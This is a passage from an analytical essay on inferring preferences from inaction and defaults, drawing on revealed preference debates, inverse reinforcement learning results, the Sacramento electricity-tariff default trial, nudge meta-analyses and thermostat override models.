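Hausman disputed parts of this critique, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answered that his response relied on the same inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends correcting choices on different grounds, separating how well someone reasons from whether her attitudes fit together. If a resident wants a smaller bill, knows that cooler nights would reduce it and doesn't mind a cool bedroom, then heating the house all night conflicts with her own attitudes. A designer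 can say so without supposing that the resident has a perfect reasoner inside her. But the designer has to learn those attitudes from the resident, since the log records only that the heating was on.

### The case for sticking to behaviour

Johanna Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that an analyst must refer to a person's beliefs, but only when describing her options. The description should match what she believes about the options and include any feature she perceives whose presence or absence would change her choice. If a man eats at one pizzeria believing that its rival is closed, he isn't choosing between the two, so we can't infer from his dinner which he prefers.

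Under these rules, the resident who thinks her thermostat is locked has a menu with only one option. The designer can't infer from her leaving the setting alone whether she prefers 19 or 21 degrees. So Thoma's version of revealed preference does not support counting the silence of unaware people as approval, and its critics agree on this point.

Its advantage is that it assumes little about what people are thinking. In her *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma recommends describing preferences at whatever level of detail captures people's choices in the setting of interest, and only then asking which mental states explain the pattern. Starting with a theory of what people have in mind may prejudge the answer. A utility company can follow this advice with some success. If it has records of how many participants override a two-degree change at each outdoor temperature, it can forecast next week's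 overrides without deciding whether the participants who don't override are comfortable, frugal or distracted.

Beck (2024) objects that the features that would change someone's choice are exactly the ones her preferences depend on, so Thoma's rules reintroduce preferences under a different name. Beck also adapts one of Thoma's examples, a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings. An analyst who watched her only on ordinary days would wrongly conclude that she always prefers coffee.

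Background systems often work from partial records. A year of uneventful records from a healthy household doesn't show what its members would want when one of them is ill. A description of people's past choices is enough to predict their choices while conditions stay much the same, but it is a weak basis for a system that will change those conditions or that is presented as acting for their benefit.

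### Why more behaviour cannot settle the matter

It would be convenient if a long enough record could separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't do so by itself. They describe a person by two parts. A reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation, and represents what she wants. A planner p turns that reward function into behaviour, and contains all her skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the result:

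p(R) = behaviour

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any account of what a person wants, provided she could be making the mistakes that would reconcile that account with her behaviour.

A thermostat untouched at 19 °C fits at least three ordinary accounts equally well.

| Account | What the resident wants | How she comes to leave it alone | What would help her |
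|---|---|---|---|
| Thrift | A warmer room, but a low bill even more | She weighs warmth against cost | Cheaper heating |
| Ignorance | A warmer room | She doesn't know she can change the setting | Someone to show her the control |
| Contentment | 19 °C | She has no reason to change it | Nothing |

The log is equally probable under each account, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change their relative odds. An experiment could distinguish between them. The thrifty resident would turn up the heating if its price fell, and the ignorant one would do so if someone explained the controls. But these predictions assume that people who want warmth will take it when they can get it easily and cheaply.

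Armstrong and Mindermann show that a person's preferences remain uncertain even if the observer already knows what the person would do in any situation, so no experiment could remove the uncertainty.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an account of a person's behaviour by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. They found that three absurd accounts are about as simple as any. In the first, the person wants nothing and merely behaves as she does. In the second, she wants only to perform exactly the actions she performs, and she succeeds. In the third, she hates each of those actions and always picks the one she likes least. These accounts are simple because a program can build each one from the behaviour itself with a few extra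 instructions.

Any sensible account of a person's behaviour has an opposite of nearly the same length. A program can produce it by reversing both what the person wants and how she plans, which leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. For example, the opposite of a resident who is content at 19 °C and chooses well is one who finds 19 °C the worst temperature and reliably chooses the worst.

This kind of tie matters for a system that acts for people, because one account would have it warm the room and another would have it leave the room alone. It would hardly matter in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post explaining the result, points out that two theories with identical predictions are equally useful for making predictions.

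Despite this result, nobody thinks residents reliably choose what they like least, and Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally. They conclude that people share assumptions, not learned from behaviour alone, about what others want and how they err. Parts of the argument are less certain than the basic theorem. The comparison of program lengths depends on using a reasonable programming language, and the claim that sensible accounts are more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture. Still, a designer can't avoid making an assumption by collecting more data, and would do better to write the assumption down and ask when it fails.

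A common choice is noisy rationality. It assumes that people usually take the better action and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If changing a setting would be worth d more than leaving it, then

P(leaves it) = 1 / (1 + eᵈ)

This formula, like the assumption that quiet days are independent, fails when one cause keeps someone quiet for weeks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warmer setting is worth one unit more to a resident than the current one, after subtracting the effort of changing it. The formula gives her a 27 percent chance of leaving the thermostat alone on any day, against 50 percent for someone who is indifferent. After thirty days without a change, a program using the formula would favour indifference by more than 100 million to one, even if she had forgotten on the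 first day that the thermostat existed.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, used noisy rationality to infer a person's preferences from only how she has left her surroundings, on the theory that people have already arranged them to suit themselves. This use is more ambitious because the method needs no ratings, corrections or record of anyone's actions.

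In their main example, a woman called Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and she forgets to mention that the robot shouldn't break it. The robot can see that the vase is intact and knows that Alice has been moving around the room. It then reasons as follows:

1. It considers different things Alice might want, such as reaching a certain door, keeping vases whole or walking on carpet.
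2. For each possibility, it works out the paths that a noisily rational Alice might have taken before the robot arrived.
3. It adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end with the room as it now looks.
4. It picks the preferences that make the present room most likely, starting from a mild prior assumption about their size.
5. It combines these preferences with its instructions, using a weight to set the balance.

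In symbols, if θ stands for Alice's preferences and s₀ for the present state, the robot looks for the θ that best explains s₀, where

P(s₀ | θ) = sum over all possible pasts of P(past and s₀ | θ)

Suppose someone indifferent to vases would walk through this one and break it on half her trips, and someone who cares never would. One trip that leaves the vase whole doubles the odds that Alice cares. Five independent trips that all leave it whole multiply the odds by 32. A carpet looks the same whether or not she enjoys walking on it, so its condition gives very little evidence about her tastes.

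Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated grid worlds, with Alice's starting position known. They compared it with a robot that followed its instructions literally, one that avoided changing anything, and one that avoided making future states unreachable. All except the literal robot spared the vase. When the researchers added a moving toy train, the robot that avoided change immediately broke the train to stop it from moving, while the robot using the new method left it running.

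The method could also infer tasks. The robot inferred from two apples in a basket near some trees that Alice wanted apples, and it began to harvest them, which none of the other robots did. In another world, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. The robot correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and supplied the remaining battery even when its instructions didn't mention the train. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because using up a battery to power a train looks almost the same as wanting to get rid of it.

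The method failed when the vase stood far from any sensible route for Alice. She had never had a chance to break it, so the intact vase was no evidence of her wishes, and the robot walked through it. When the researchers had the robot treat every starting position as equally likely, it took into account routes on which she could have broken the vase, and avoided it. As with silence, whether a state is informative therefore depends on exposure.

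The robot also needs to know how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, almost any goal could explain the state of the room. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid but may miss what she wants. For example, if it assumes she has had 100 steps, finding only two apples would suggest that she hardly cares about apples.

These worlds were simple enough for the robot to list every state, and the researchers supplied both the rules of each world and the features that Alice might care about. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), David Lindner, Rohin Shah and colleagues removed some of this help by training neural networks to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably led to it. Their program could reproduce particular skills in simulated robots from a single state. But that state came from a program that already performed the skill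 as well as possible. The experiment therefore guaranteed that the surroundings were optimised, which is the assumption most open to doubt in homes.

### When nobody arranged the surroundings to suit themselves

Before inferring a preference from the state of something, a designer has to consider what that state would be if nobody had cared about it. If it would be much the same, the state is poor evidence of a preference. An intact vase is informative because a careless person would probably have broken it. A thermostat setting is usually poor evidence, since someone who doesn't care about the temperature would leave it as it was.

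Inherited settings are the clearest case. A tenant who moved in last week finds the heating at 19 °C because the previous tenant liked it or an installer left it there. A method that assumes she has had years to change it will treat someone else's choice as hers. Shah and colleagues' method has a parameter for how long the person has been acting, but a thermostat may have no record of when the household changed.

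A shared home may reflect several people's wishes without matching any of them. If one resident wants 17 degrees and another wants 21, they may settle on 19, and a program that assumes a single resident will infer a preference that neither has. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling surroundings as the work of several people with different goals, but leave this to future research. Such a model still wouldn't show whether the compromise was fair, since one resident may have given up.

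Arrangements can also reflect what people can afford. If a program doesn't represent money, a cold flat looks like the home of someone who likes the cold. Adding the price of heating lets the program consider that the person needs to save, but it may be unable to tell that need from a taste for cold rooms, just as it couldn't tell a wish to run the train from a dislike of batteries. Mistaking the need for a taste would matter most in the homes where Korus-Du and colleagues fear that harmful underheating will be mistaken for successful conservation.

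Background systems add a difficulty that is absent from the vase example, where Alice had arranged the room before the robot arrived. A thermostat that has set its own schedule for two winters has partly created the conditions it measures. If it set the temperature to 19 °C and then treats the steady 19 °C as a sign of what the residents want, it is using its own guess as evidence that the guess was right.

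## Separating preference from the pull of a default

When a utility puts customers on a new electricity tariff and lets them leave, most stay, but when it invites similar customers to sign up for the same tariff, most don't. If the utility treated silence as approval, it would conclude that most people prefer the new tariff in the first case and the old one in the second. At least one of these conclusions is wrong, and a utility that has tried only one default can't tell whether its own conclusion is wrong.

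### Why people keep a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) attributes the pull of defaults to ease, endorsement and endowment. Keeping a default takes no effort, people may see it as advice from whoever set it, and they may feel they already have it, so giving it up feels like a loss. People also keep defaults because they aren't paying attention, or because they agree with them.

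Suppose a household stays on a tariff that charges more for electricity in the evening. Staying shows at most that leaving didn't seem worth the effort. It is stronger evidence of a preference when leaving takes less effort, so a utility that wants to learn from silence has a reason to make leaving easy. But if nobody in the household opened the letter about the tariff, the household's silence is no evidence of a preference, however easy it is to leave.

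A household may also assume that the utility chose the tariff because it suits most customers. The household's silence then reflects trust in the utility. That trust may be well placed, but the utility can't count the silence as independent confirmation that it chose well.

Reference points are harder to deal with because they can change the preference itself. After a summer on the new tariff, a household may compare every alternative with that tariff, and give more weight to what it would lose by switching than to what it would gain. The household would then prefer to stay, but it might have preferred the old tariff if the utility had left it there. Its silence is a reason not to move it now, but doesn't show that the utility was right to move it in the first place.

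Finally, the household may have wanted the tariff all along. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports that people's susceptibility to nudges (changes to how a choice is presented, such as setting a default) depends on whether they already wanted the option. If so, people who keep a default are more likely to favour it than people who reject it, and silence is at least weak evidence of approval.

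### The Sacramento pricing trial

Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020), in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, analysed an experiment that helps to separate preference from the pull of a default. Sacramento's public utility ran it from 2011 to 2013 with two new summer tariffs. The standard rate started at about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. The critical peak tariff charged 75 cents from 4 to 7 pm on twelve days each summer, with at least a day's notice, and slightly less than the standard rate at other times. The time-of-use tariff charged 27 cents during the same three hours on every working weekday.

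The utility assigned households to groups at random. It invited some by letter, door hanger and phone to join one of the tariffs. It told others that they would be put on one unless they opted out by phone, text or email. A control group of about 46,000 households heard nothing and stayed on the standard rate. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups should come from how the utility enrolled them, not from what they wanted beforehand.

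About 20 percent of the invited households joined. When the utility enrolled households by default, 96 percent of those assigned to the critical peak tariff and 98 percent of those assigned to the time-of-use tariff were on it when it started. At the end of the second summer, 89 and 93 percent were still on it, excluding households that had moved. The utility had expected only about half to stay. More than 70 percent of households were therefore passive: they would neither join if invited nor leave if enrolled.

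The trial allows an estimate of the passive households' average response, although they can't be identified individually because those that stayed on the tariff by default are mixed with others that would have joined anyway. During peak hours on critical days, the group enrolled by default used 0.305 kilowatt-hours per hour less than the control group, including households that had left the tariff. The invited group used 0.129 less, including households that never joined. Only passive households ended up on different tariffs in the two groups, so they should account for the difference of 0.176. They made up about 73 percent of households over the two summers, so dividing 0.176 by 0.73 gives an average cut of 0.24 kilowatt-hours per hour for each passive household.

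Fowlie and colleagues describe this response as roughly half that of households that signed up when invited. The average cuts in each peak hour show that the ratio varied with the tariff and the day.

| Tariff and days | Active joiners (kWh) | Passive households (kWh) | Passive cut as share of joiners' cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical peak tariff, critical days | 0.658 | 0.242 | 37% |
| Critical peak tariff, other weekdays | 0.146 | 0.089 | 61% |
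| Time-of-use tariff, critical days | 0.480 | 0.051 | 11% |
| Time-of-use tariff, other weekdays | 0.287 | 0.059 | 21% |

The averages don't show how many passive households responded to the critical peak tariff. If 37 percent of them had acted exactly like active joiners on critical days and the rest had ignored the tariff, the average would be the same. Still, some households that hadn't signed up for the tariff clearly noticed its prices. The passive households' average cut on critical days grew from 0.19 in the first summer to 0.31 in the second, while the active joiners' cut shrank from 0.71 to 0.59. Fowlie and colleagues take this as a sign that passive households got used to the tariff. But a household that resented paying 75 cents would also turn down the air conditioning, so the larger cut doesn't show that they liked it.

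### Why inattention fits best

To find out why so many households kept their default tariff, Fowlie and colleagues applied the new tariffs to each household's electricity use in 2011, before the trial. About half would have saved money on the critical peak tariff without changing their habits, and about a third on the time-of-use tariff. Households' choices had almost nothing to do with these savings. If they had weighed the savings against the effort of switching, those with the most to gain should have been the most likely to join and the least likely to leave. Of the households that left the critical peak tariff, 48 percent would have saved by staying, as would 60 percent of those that left the time-of-use tariff.

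To explain these choices by effort alone, the researchers had to assume that people found making a phone call or sending an email implausibly burdensome. Procrastination didn't fit well either. A deadline should prompt people who keep putting off a worthwhile switch to make it. The invited households had to join by 1 June 2012, but the link between how much they could save and whether they joined was still very weak.

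Inattention explains the pattern better, and the inattention may have been reasonable. For more than nine in ten households, the new tariff would have changed the bill by less than $10 a month. Fowlie and colleagues estimate that working out the better choice would have saved the average household between $3 and $14 over two years if it kept its habits, which may not be worth the time.

The utility also sent enrolled households a reminder before the second summer, which led to a statistically significant rise in departures. So some households that had been silent left once the reminder drew their attention to the tariff. But only 5 to 7 percent of the households enrolled by default left during the trial, so most stayed even after a reminder and a summer of bills. Their silence by then is better evidence of approval than their silence at the start, because they had more chances to notice what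 they were paying.

A survey at the end of the trial supports this. Fewer than 7 percent of the participants who answered disagreed that they wanted to stay on their plan. Almost 90 percent were satisfied with it, compared with 80 percent of the control group. But only 26 percent of those enrolled by default answered, and the survey didn't include households that had already left. Customers also thought well of this utility, and the trial couldn't rule out that some stayed because they took the default as its recommendation. With a less trusted company, more customers might leave the plan.

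### What people who resist a default reveal

Suppose, rounding the Sacramento figures, that 20 percent of households join the tariff when invited and 90 percent stay when enrolled. Then 20 percent end up on the tariff and 10 percent end up off it under either default, while the other 70 percent follow the default. If the households that resist a default know what they want, at least 20 percent of households prefer the tariff and at least 10 percent prefer the standard rate. Any share of the remaining 70 percent could prefer the tariff, so the total who prefer it could be anywhere from 20 to 90 percent.

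A utility that had only tried enrolling people by default would see 90 of every 100 households stay silent. Only 20 of those 90, or 22 percent, would have signed up if asked, and the utility could not tell them from the other 70 by their silence.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, propose starting with the people whose choice doesn't depend on the default, whom they call consistent choosers. The share of them who prefer the tariff is

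joined when invited / (joined when invited + left when enrolled) = 20 / (20 + 10) = 2/3

The method doesn't require anyone to face both defaults. The 20 percent come from one group and the 10 percent from another, and random assignment makes it reasonable to combine them. Random assignment, or something equivalent, is one of four conditions the calculation depends on.

Another condition is that the default doesn't change what people prefer. Effort and inattention meet this condition because they affect what people do without changing which tariff they prefer. Reference points violate it, and advice may too if it changes people's minds about which tariff suits them.

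The method also assumes that consistent choosers are right about what they want. Goldin and Reck point out that it fails if people make the same mistake under every default. This may be a problem for the Sacramento results, because nearly half of the households that left the critical peak tariff would have saved money on it. Some may have disliked it for other reasons, such as having to keep track of the time, but others may have misjudged their bills, in which case the two-thirds figure is too low.

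The last condition is that nobody is contrary, meaning that they would join if invited but leave if enrolled. Contrary people would look like consistent choosers in both groups and move the estimate towards one half. If some households might be contrary, the share of consistent choosers who prefer the tariff could be anywhere from two thirds upwards, and the range for all households widens to between 10 and 100 percent.

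### Extending the answer to everyone else

Even if two thirds of consistent choosers prefer the tariff, they make up only 30 percent of households in the rounded example. To apply the figure to the other 70 percent, the designer has to assume what Goldin and Reck call consistency independence, which means that people who prefer the tariff are neither more nor less likely than others to follow the default. The exact relation is

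share of everyone = share of consistent choosers − cov / fraction who are consistent

where cov is the covariance between preferring the tariff and choosing consistently. It is positive if people who prefer the tariff are more likely than others to resist the default, and negative if they are less likely. Under consistency independence it is zero, and two thirds of all households prefer the tariff.

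Goldin and Reck warn that this assumption "is likely to fail in many applications." One reason is that people make more effort when they have more at stake. Suppose 60 of the 70 passive households would save $3 a month on the tariff, which isn't enough to make them sign up. The 10 that leave would each lose $30 a month. Then 80 of the 100 households prefer the tariff, if they care only about the money, and the two-thirds estimate is too low. Or the 20 that join might save a lot, while 50 of the passive households would lose a few dollars. Then only 40 of the 100 prefer it. In both cases the utility would see 20 households join and 10 leave.

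Personal traits can cause the same problem. If retired people read their letters more carefully and also find it easier to avoid the evening peak, consistent choosers will include too many people who like the tariff. A utility can correct for this by comparing households of the same type, but only for traits it has recorded.

Goldin and Reck applied these corrections to pension enrolment at a large American firm. Enrolment was 49.1 percent when employees had to sign up and 85.9 percent after the firm made it the default. Among consistent choosers, 77.7 percent preferred to be enrolled. But groups of employees with more consistent choosers also had more people who wanted a pension, which suggests that those who followed the default were less likely to want one. When the researchers matched employees by pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that 71 percent of those who followed the default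 preferred enrolment. When they assumed instead that the remaining differences in consistency came from what each person had at stake, the estimate fell to 56 percent. Under both estimates, most people who followed the default preferred enrolment, but the gap between the two comes entirely from an assumption about why people follow defaults.

A designer can reduce this dependence on assumptions by randomly varying how easily people can resist the default, without changing what they prefer. For example, a utility might send some households a clearer letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the letter raises the share that joins when invited from 20 to 25 percent, and the share that leaves when enrolled from 10 to 25 percent. The letter has then turned 20 percent of households from followers into consistent choosers. A quarter of these households want the tariff (5 of the 20 points), compared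 with two thirds of those who already chose consistently. The Sacramento trial ran only half of this test. Its reminder led some enrolled households to leave, but invited households could no longer join by then, so the trial couldn't show how many of them a reminder would have persuaded.

All these corrections assume that people who follow the default have an underlying preference. If Infante and colleagues are right that people may have no consistent underlying preferences, some of the 70 percent may not prefer either tariff. Goldin and Reck allow for this view, under which the calculation covers only the consistent choosers.

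### How strong defaults usually are

The Sacramento default raised participation by more than 70 percentage points, which is unusually large. Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, and found that making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely: the default had a clear positive effect in 46 cases, had no clear effect in ten, and reduced uptake in two. Defaults had less effect in environmental decisions, and more when people saw them as advice or as the status quo.

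Such averages may be too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues found little sign of this publication bias and estimated that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. But they caution that their tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

The dispute sharpened in 2022, after Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results on nudges of all kinds and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for that bias and got 0.04. For the category that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12 (plausible range 0 to 0.43), so they could not say whether such nudges have any effect on average. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects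 of nudge interventions*, also got an average near zero for all nudges but named defaults as an exception. They cited Jachimowicz and colleagues as support, so the exception depends on that earlier analysis and its tests for bias.

Newer work hasn't settled the matter. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes an analysis that combined 14 earlier ones, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. After correction for publication bias, the average effect of nudges was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to how the 2022 corrections worked. Of the results that Mertens and colleagues collected, 91 percent are positive. The corrections assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, which implies that many negative results went unpublished. But the data would look much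 the same if most nudges had weak positive effects and a few had strong ones. Using only the positive results, Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. This answers a narrower question, because leaving out the negative results makes it impossible to say how often nudges fail or backfire.

For defaults alone, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) estimates an average effect of 0.58, but from only 14 results, with a range of 0.17 to 1.00. The dispute over the average for all nudges has little bearing on whether defaults can be powerful, because randomised trials such as Sacramento's have measured large effects directly. But it does mean a designer can't take 27 points from the literature and subtract them from another system's acceptance rate. The effect there could be 5 points or 75, and the only way to find out is to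 vary the default.

### When accepting a default nearly matched a stated choice

Gonçalves and Jagadish (2016), in *Bsmooth*, found an effect of about 5 points in a study of database searches. Someone who types "tom hanks" into a film database might mean the actor, a character or a title. The researchers' system guessed which, and the user could accept the guess or pick another meaning. If users accepted the guess out of laziness, the system would learn its own mistakes.

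To measure the pull of a default, Gonçalves and Jagadish paid online workers 10 cents a task to interpret 62 search terms, with ten workers for each term. Some workers saw the possible meanings with none selected and had to tick the best. Others saw them with the system's guess already selected, which was correct for 60 percent of the terms. On average, the share of workers who accepted the guess was only 5.1 percentage points higher than the share who picked that meaning when none was selected. For "angelina jolie", 80 percent accepted the guess and 71 percent picked it without the default.

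The gap might have been small only because the system's guesses were often good, so the researchers repeated the experiment with new workers and preselected the meaning the system ranked least likely. The gap was 4.8 points. For "forrest gump", 10 percent accepted the least likely meaning, which nobody had picked when it wasn't preselected. Most workers who disagreed with a default therefore changed it, so by Bayes' rule, accepting a default is strong evidence of agreement.

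The comparison is rough, because the gap varied a good deal between terms and only workers without a default could tick more than one meaning. But these details can't explain such a large contrast with Sacramento, and the two settings differ in almost everything that keeps people silent. The workers had to answer the question to get paid, and the alternatives were one click away on the same screen. Most people know whether Tom Hanks is an actor, whereas a household would have to study a year of electricity use to know which tariff is cheaper. The workers also had no existing arrangement to lose.

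Some systems can create similar conditions. A thermostat could show someone standing in front of it a suggested temperature alongside warmer and cooler options, and wait for a tap. If the person accepted the suggestion, that would be good evidence of what they wanted at that moment. But this means getting the person's choice before acting, which a background system can seldom do.

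## Learning comfort from rare thermostat changes

A learning thermostat acts first and adapts to whatever corrections follow. A program that learns comfort this way usually works in a loop:

1. Every few minutes, it records the setpoint, the indoor temperature and whether anyone seems to be home.
2. It marks each moment when a person changed the setpoint.
3. It fits a model that gives the probability of an override at each temperature.
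4. It moves the setpoint to a temperature where the model predicts few overrides, usually the one that uses least energy, and starts again.

The amount of evidence in thermostat records can depend on an assumption about when people were home. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, used data from ecobee thermostats, which detect people by their movement. Motion sensors of this kind rarely go off in an empty room, but when someone is there, they detect that person only about a third of the time. Kane and Sharma therefore counted gaps of up to 30 minutes between detections as time at home. They had about 4,000 manual changes of 1 to 2°F to study when they filled no gaps, and about 10,000 when they filled gaps of up to two hours.

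It is also hard to identify the changes residents made. The ecobee data gives the average setpoint over each five minutes, so a resident who went from 68 to 72°F halfway through would appear to have chosen 70. Some recorded changes were not made by anyone. In *Genie*, Balaji, Koh and colleagues (2016) describe thermostats in a university office building whose settings moved repeatedly in the middle of the night, and one whose setting jumped by an impossible 12°F. A program that learned from these thermostats would have mistaken the movements of a broken slider for someone's preferences. The researchers left the faulty thermostats out of their analysis.

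### A model of override probability

Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues (2024), in *CityLearn v2*, describe software for testing control programs on simulated neighbourhoods. Its residents can override their thermostats, with a probability that depends on the indoor temperature T:

P(override) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bT))

The numbers a and b come from real thermostat records. The software uses one curve for turning the setpoint up and another for turning it down. In the curve for turning it up, b is negative, so an upward override becomes less likely as the room gets warmer.

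Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker (2024), in *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec*, fitted such curves to homes in winter. They sorted the homes into two groups, Average and Tolerant, by the indoor temperature when people changed the thermostat. People in the Average group turned the heating up when the room was at 21.0 °C on average, and people in the Tolerant group when it was at 19.2 °C. For mornings and evenings, the Average curve has a = 17.8 and b = −1.03, and the Tolerant curve has a = 12.1 and b = −0.82. With these values, the formula gives the chance that someone turns the heating up in the next hour at a given temperature.

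| Indoor temperature | Average group | Tolerant group |
|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | 2% | 0.6% |
| 19 °C | 15% | 3% |
| 17 °C | 57% | 14% |

A controller can use these curves to work out which kind of home it is in. If hours are independent, an Average home has a 53 percent chance of staying quiet for four hours at 19 °C, and a Tolerant home has an 89 percent chance. In the study, 46 percent of homes were Tolerant, so by Bayes' rule four quiet hours would raise the chance that a home is Tolerant from 46 to 59 percent. The controller could then lower the setpoint further.

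But the curves come from only 119 of the 701 homes that Kaspar and colleagues started with. To isolate changes caused by discomfort, they kept the homes in which people tended to turn the heating up when it was cold indoors. That is a sensible way to build a model of discomfort, but the model can't be evidence that overrides generally express discomfort, because the researchers had removed the 582 homes where that tendency was weak or absent.

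Kaspar and colleagues list other limits. Overrides were rare, about one every two days. Most of them happened at ordinary temperatures such as 20 °C, where the curve gives a low probability of an override, so the model underestimates the most common kind. The model also doesn't account for history, so someone who has just come in from the snow, or has already adjusted the thermostat twice in ten minutes, gets the same probability as anyone else at that temperature.

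The label "Tolerant" may also be misleading. Kaspar and colleagues suggest that long winters may have accustomed some people to cooler rooms, and that people who buy smart thermostats and donate their data may have greener habits than most. But a household trying to save money would produce the same curve. A controller that makes the largest cuts in homes it classes as Tolerant may impose them on people who were already colder than they wanted to be.

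Nweye and colleagues tested a learning program on ten simulated homes in Montreal. Over ten rounds of training, the program reduced the number of thermostat overrides, which they used as the measure of discomfort. The simulated residents were models of override behavior, so the program couldn't have learned about discomfort that doesn't lead to an override.

### Spells that end without an override

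The logistic model gives the chance of an override in the next hour. A designer may instead want to know how long people will tolerate a setting. A spell is the time from one setpoint change to the next. Some spells end when a person overrides the setting, and others end because the schedule moves on, the resident goes out or the study stops. Spells of the second kind are called censored, because nobody knows how long the person would have tolerated the setting.

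In the simplest model, overrides arrive at a constant rate of h per hour. The chance that a spell lasts t hours without an override is then

P(no override by time t) = e^(−ht)

An unfinished spell of t hours contributes exactly this probability to the calculation. A spell that ended in an override contributes h × e^(−ht), because the person waited for t hours and then acted. The value of h that makes the whole record most likely is

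h = number of overrides / total hours in all spells, finished and unfinished

Suppose a program records 100 evenings at 19 °C. On ten of them somebody turns the heating up, after half an hour on average. On the other 90 nobody does, and the schedule changes the setting after four hours. The total time at 19 °C is 10 × 0.5 + 90 × 4 = 365 hours, so h is 10/365, or about 0.027 per hour. The model predicts an override on about 10 percent of evenings, which matches the record.

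Now suppose the program drops the 90 unfinished spells because they have no override time to enter. The remaining ten add up to 5 hours, so h becomes 2 per hour. The model now predicts that half of all residents will override within 21 minutes and that almost nobody will go the whole evening without overriding. This makes the setting look unbearable, even though nobody overrode it on nine evenings out of ten.

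Keeping the unfinished spells fixes this, but a constant rate still fits badly here, because all ten overrides came early and none came later. A better model allows for a share π of spells in which nobody would ever override at this setting:

P(no override by time t) = π + (1 − π) × e^(−ht)

In the example, π is about 0.9. As in the earlier example of quiet months, we can't tell from the times alone how many of the residents who never override are content.

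The calculation also assumes that spells end for reasons unrelated to comfort. That assumption fails if a resident leaves for a café because she is cold, since the log records only that she went out. Cold people can also get warmer without touching the thermostat. Some of the office workers that Balaji and colleagues studied used space heaters, even in summer, because the air conditioning was too strong, and one taped a folder to the ceiling to block the draught. Their spells continued without an override even though the building's settings were uncomfortable for them.

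### The 2019 study of 27,764 thermostats

Kane and Sharma's study is an early attempt to measure how soon people react, and it shows what happens when the unfinished spells are left out. They had data from 27,764 thermostats, but mainly analysed 1,410 homes whose owners reported living alone, so that one person's behaviour wouldn't mix with another's. They considered only homes with at least ten manual changes. They recorded each change's size and the time since the previous setpoint change, but only if the resident seemed to have been home throughout and less than two hours had passed.

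Larger changes came sooner. Half of the 2°F changes came within 28 minutes and half of the 8°F changes within 15. The times were nearly the same when homes with several residents were included. Kane and Sharma concluded that people act faster when they are more uncomfortable, and suggested that utilities could use the times to plan how far and for how long to move a setpoint.

The times can't support that use by themselves, because Kane and Sharma calculated them only from changes that people made. They write that half of occupants will take less than about 30 minutes to correct a setting that leaves them 2°F too cool or too warm, but their data only shows that half of the corrections of that size were made that quickly. The calculation leaves out residents who sat through the whole evening 2°F too cold and homes where people almost never touch the thermostat.

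The measured size is also that of the resident's own change, which may differ from what the system did before it. In a later dissertation, Sharma (2025) writes that occupants respond to 8°F setpoint changes within a median of about 15 minutes. But a resident who turns the dial by 8°F may be reacting to a change of 3°F, or to a change they made themselves. The median therefore doesn't show that half of a utility's customers would react that fast if the utility moved the setpoint by 8°F.

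Over half of the manual changes replaced a setting that the user had chosen earlier, so they weren't overrides of the system. Only about 30 percent came after a scheduled "home" or "sleep" setting. About a fifth of users followed their first change with several more in a row. Kane and Sharma link this to the common but mistaken belief that a thermostat works like a valve, so that turning it up further warms the room faster. If someone turns the dial to 26 °C for speed and then back to 21 °C, a program that averaged the two settings would overestimate her preferred temperature by 2.5 degrees.

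Many of the changes may not have been responses to discomfort either. The largest group came within ten minutes of the previous change, which Kane and Sharma attribute to people who noticed or anticipated the new setting. Many of those people must have acted before the room temperature had changed much. About 42 percent of changes reduced energy use, and these came faster than the rest. Some surely corrected rooms that were too warm in winter or too cold in summer, but residents may have made others to cut heating or cooling before bed or work. Kane and Sharma treated all changes made while someone was home as attempts to get comfortable, because about 60 percent increased energy use.

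### Thermostats that people hardly touch

People in homes with ten or more changes had at least found the controls, but offices are different. Balaji and colleagues followed 152 office zones, each with its own thermostat, for 21 months. They also gave some occupants Genie, a web app that worked like the thermostat but with a wider range. Even with both, 81 percent of the zones had fewer than five interactions a month.

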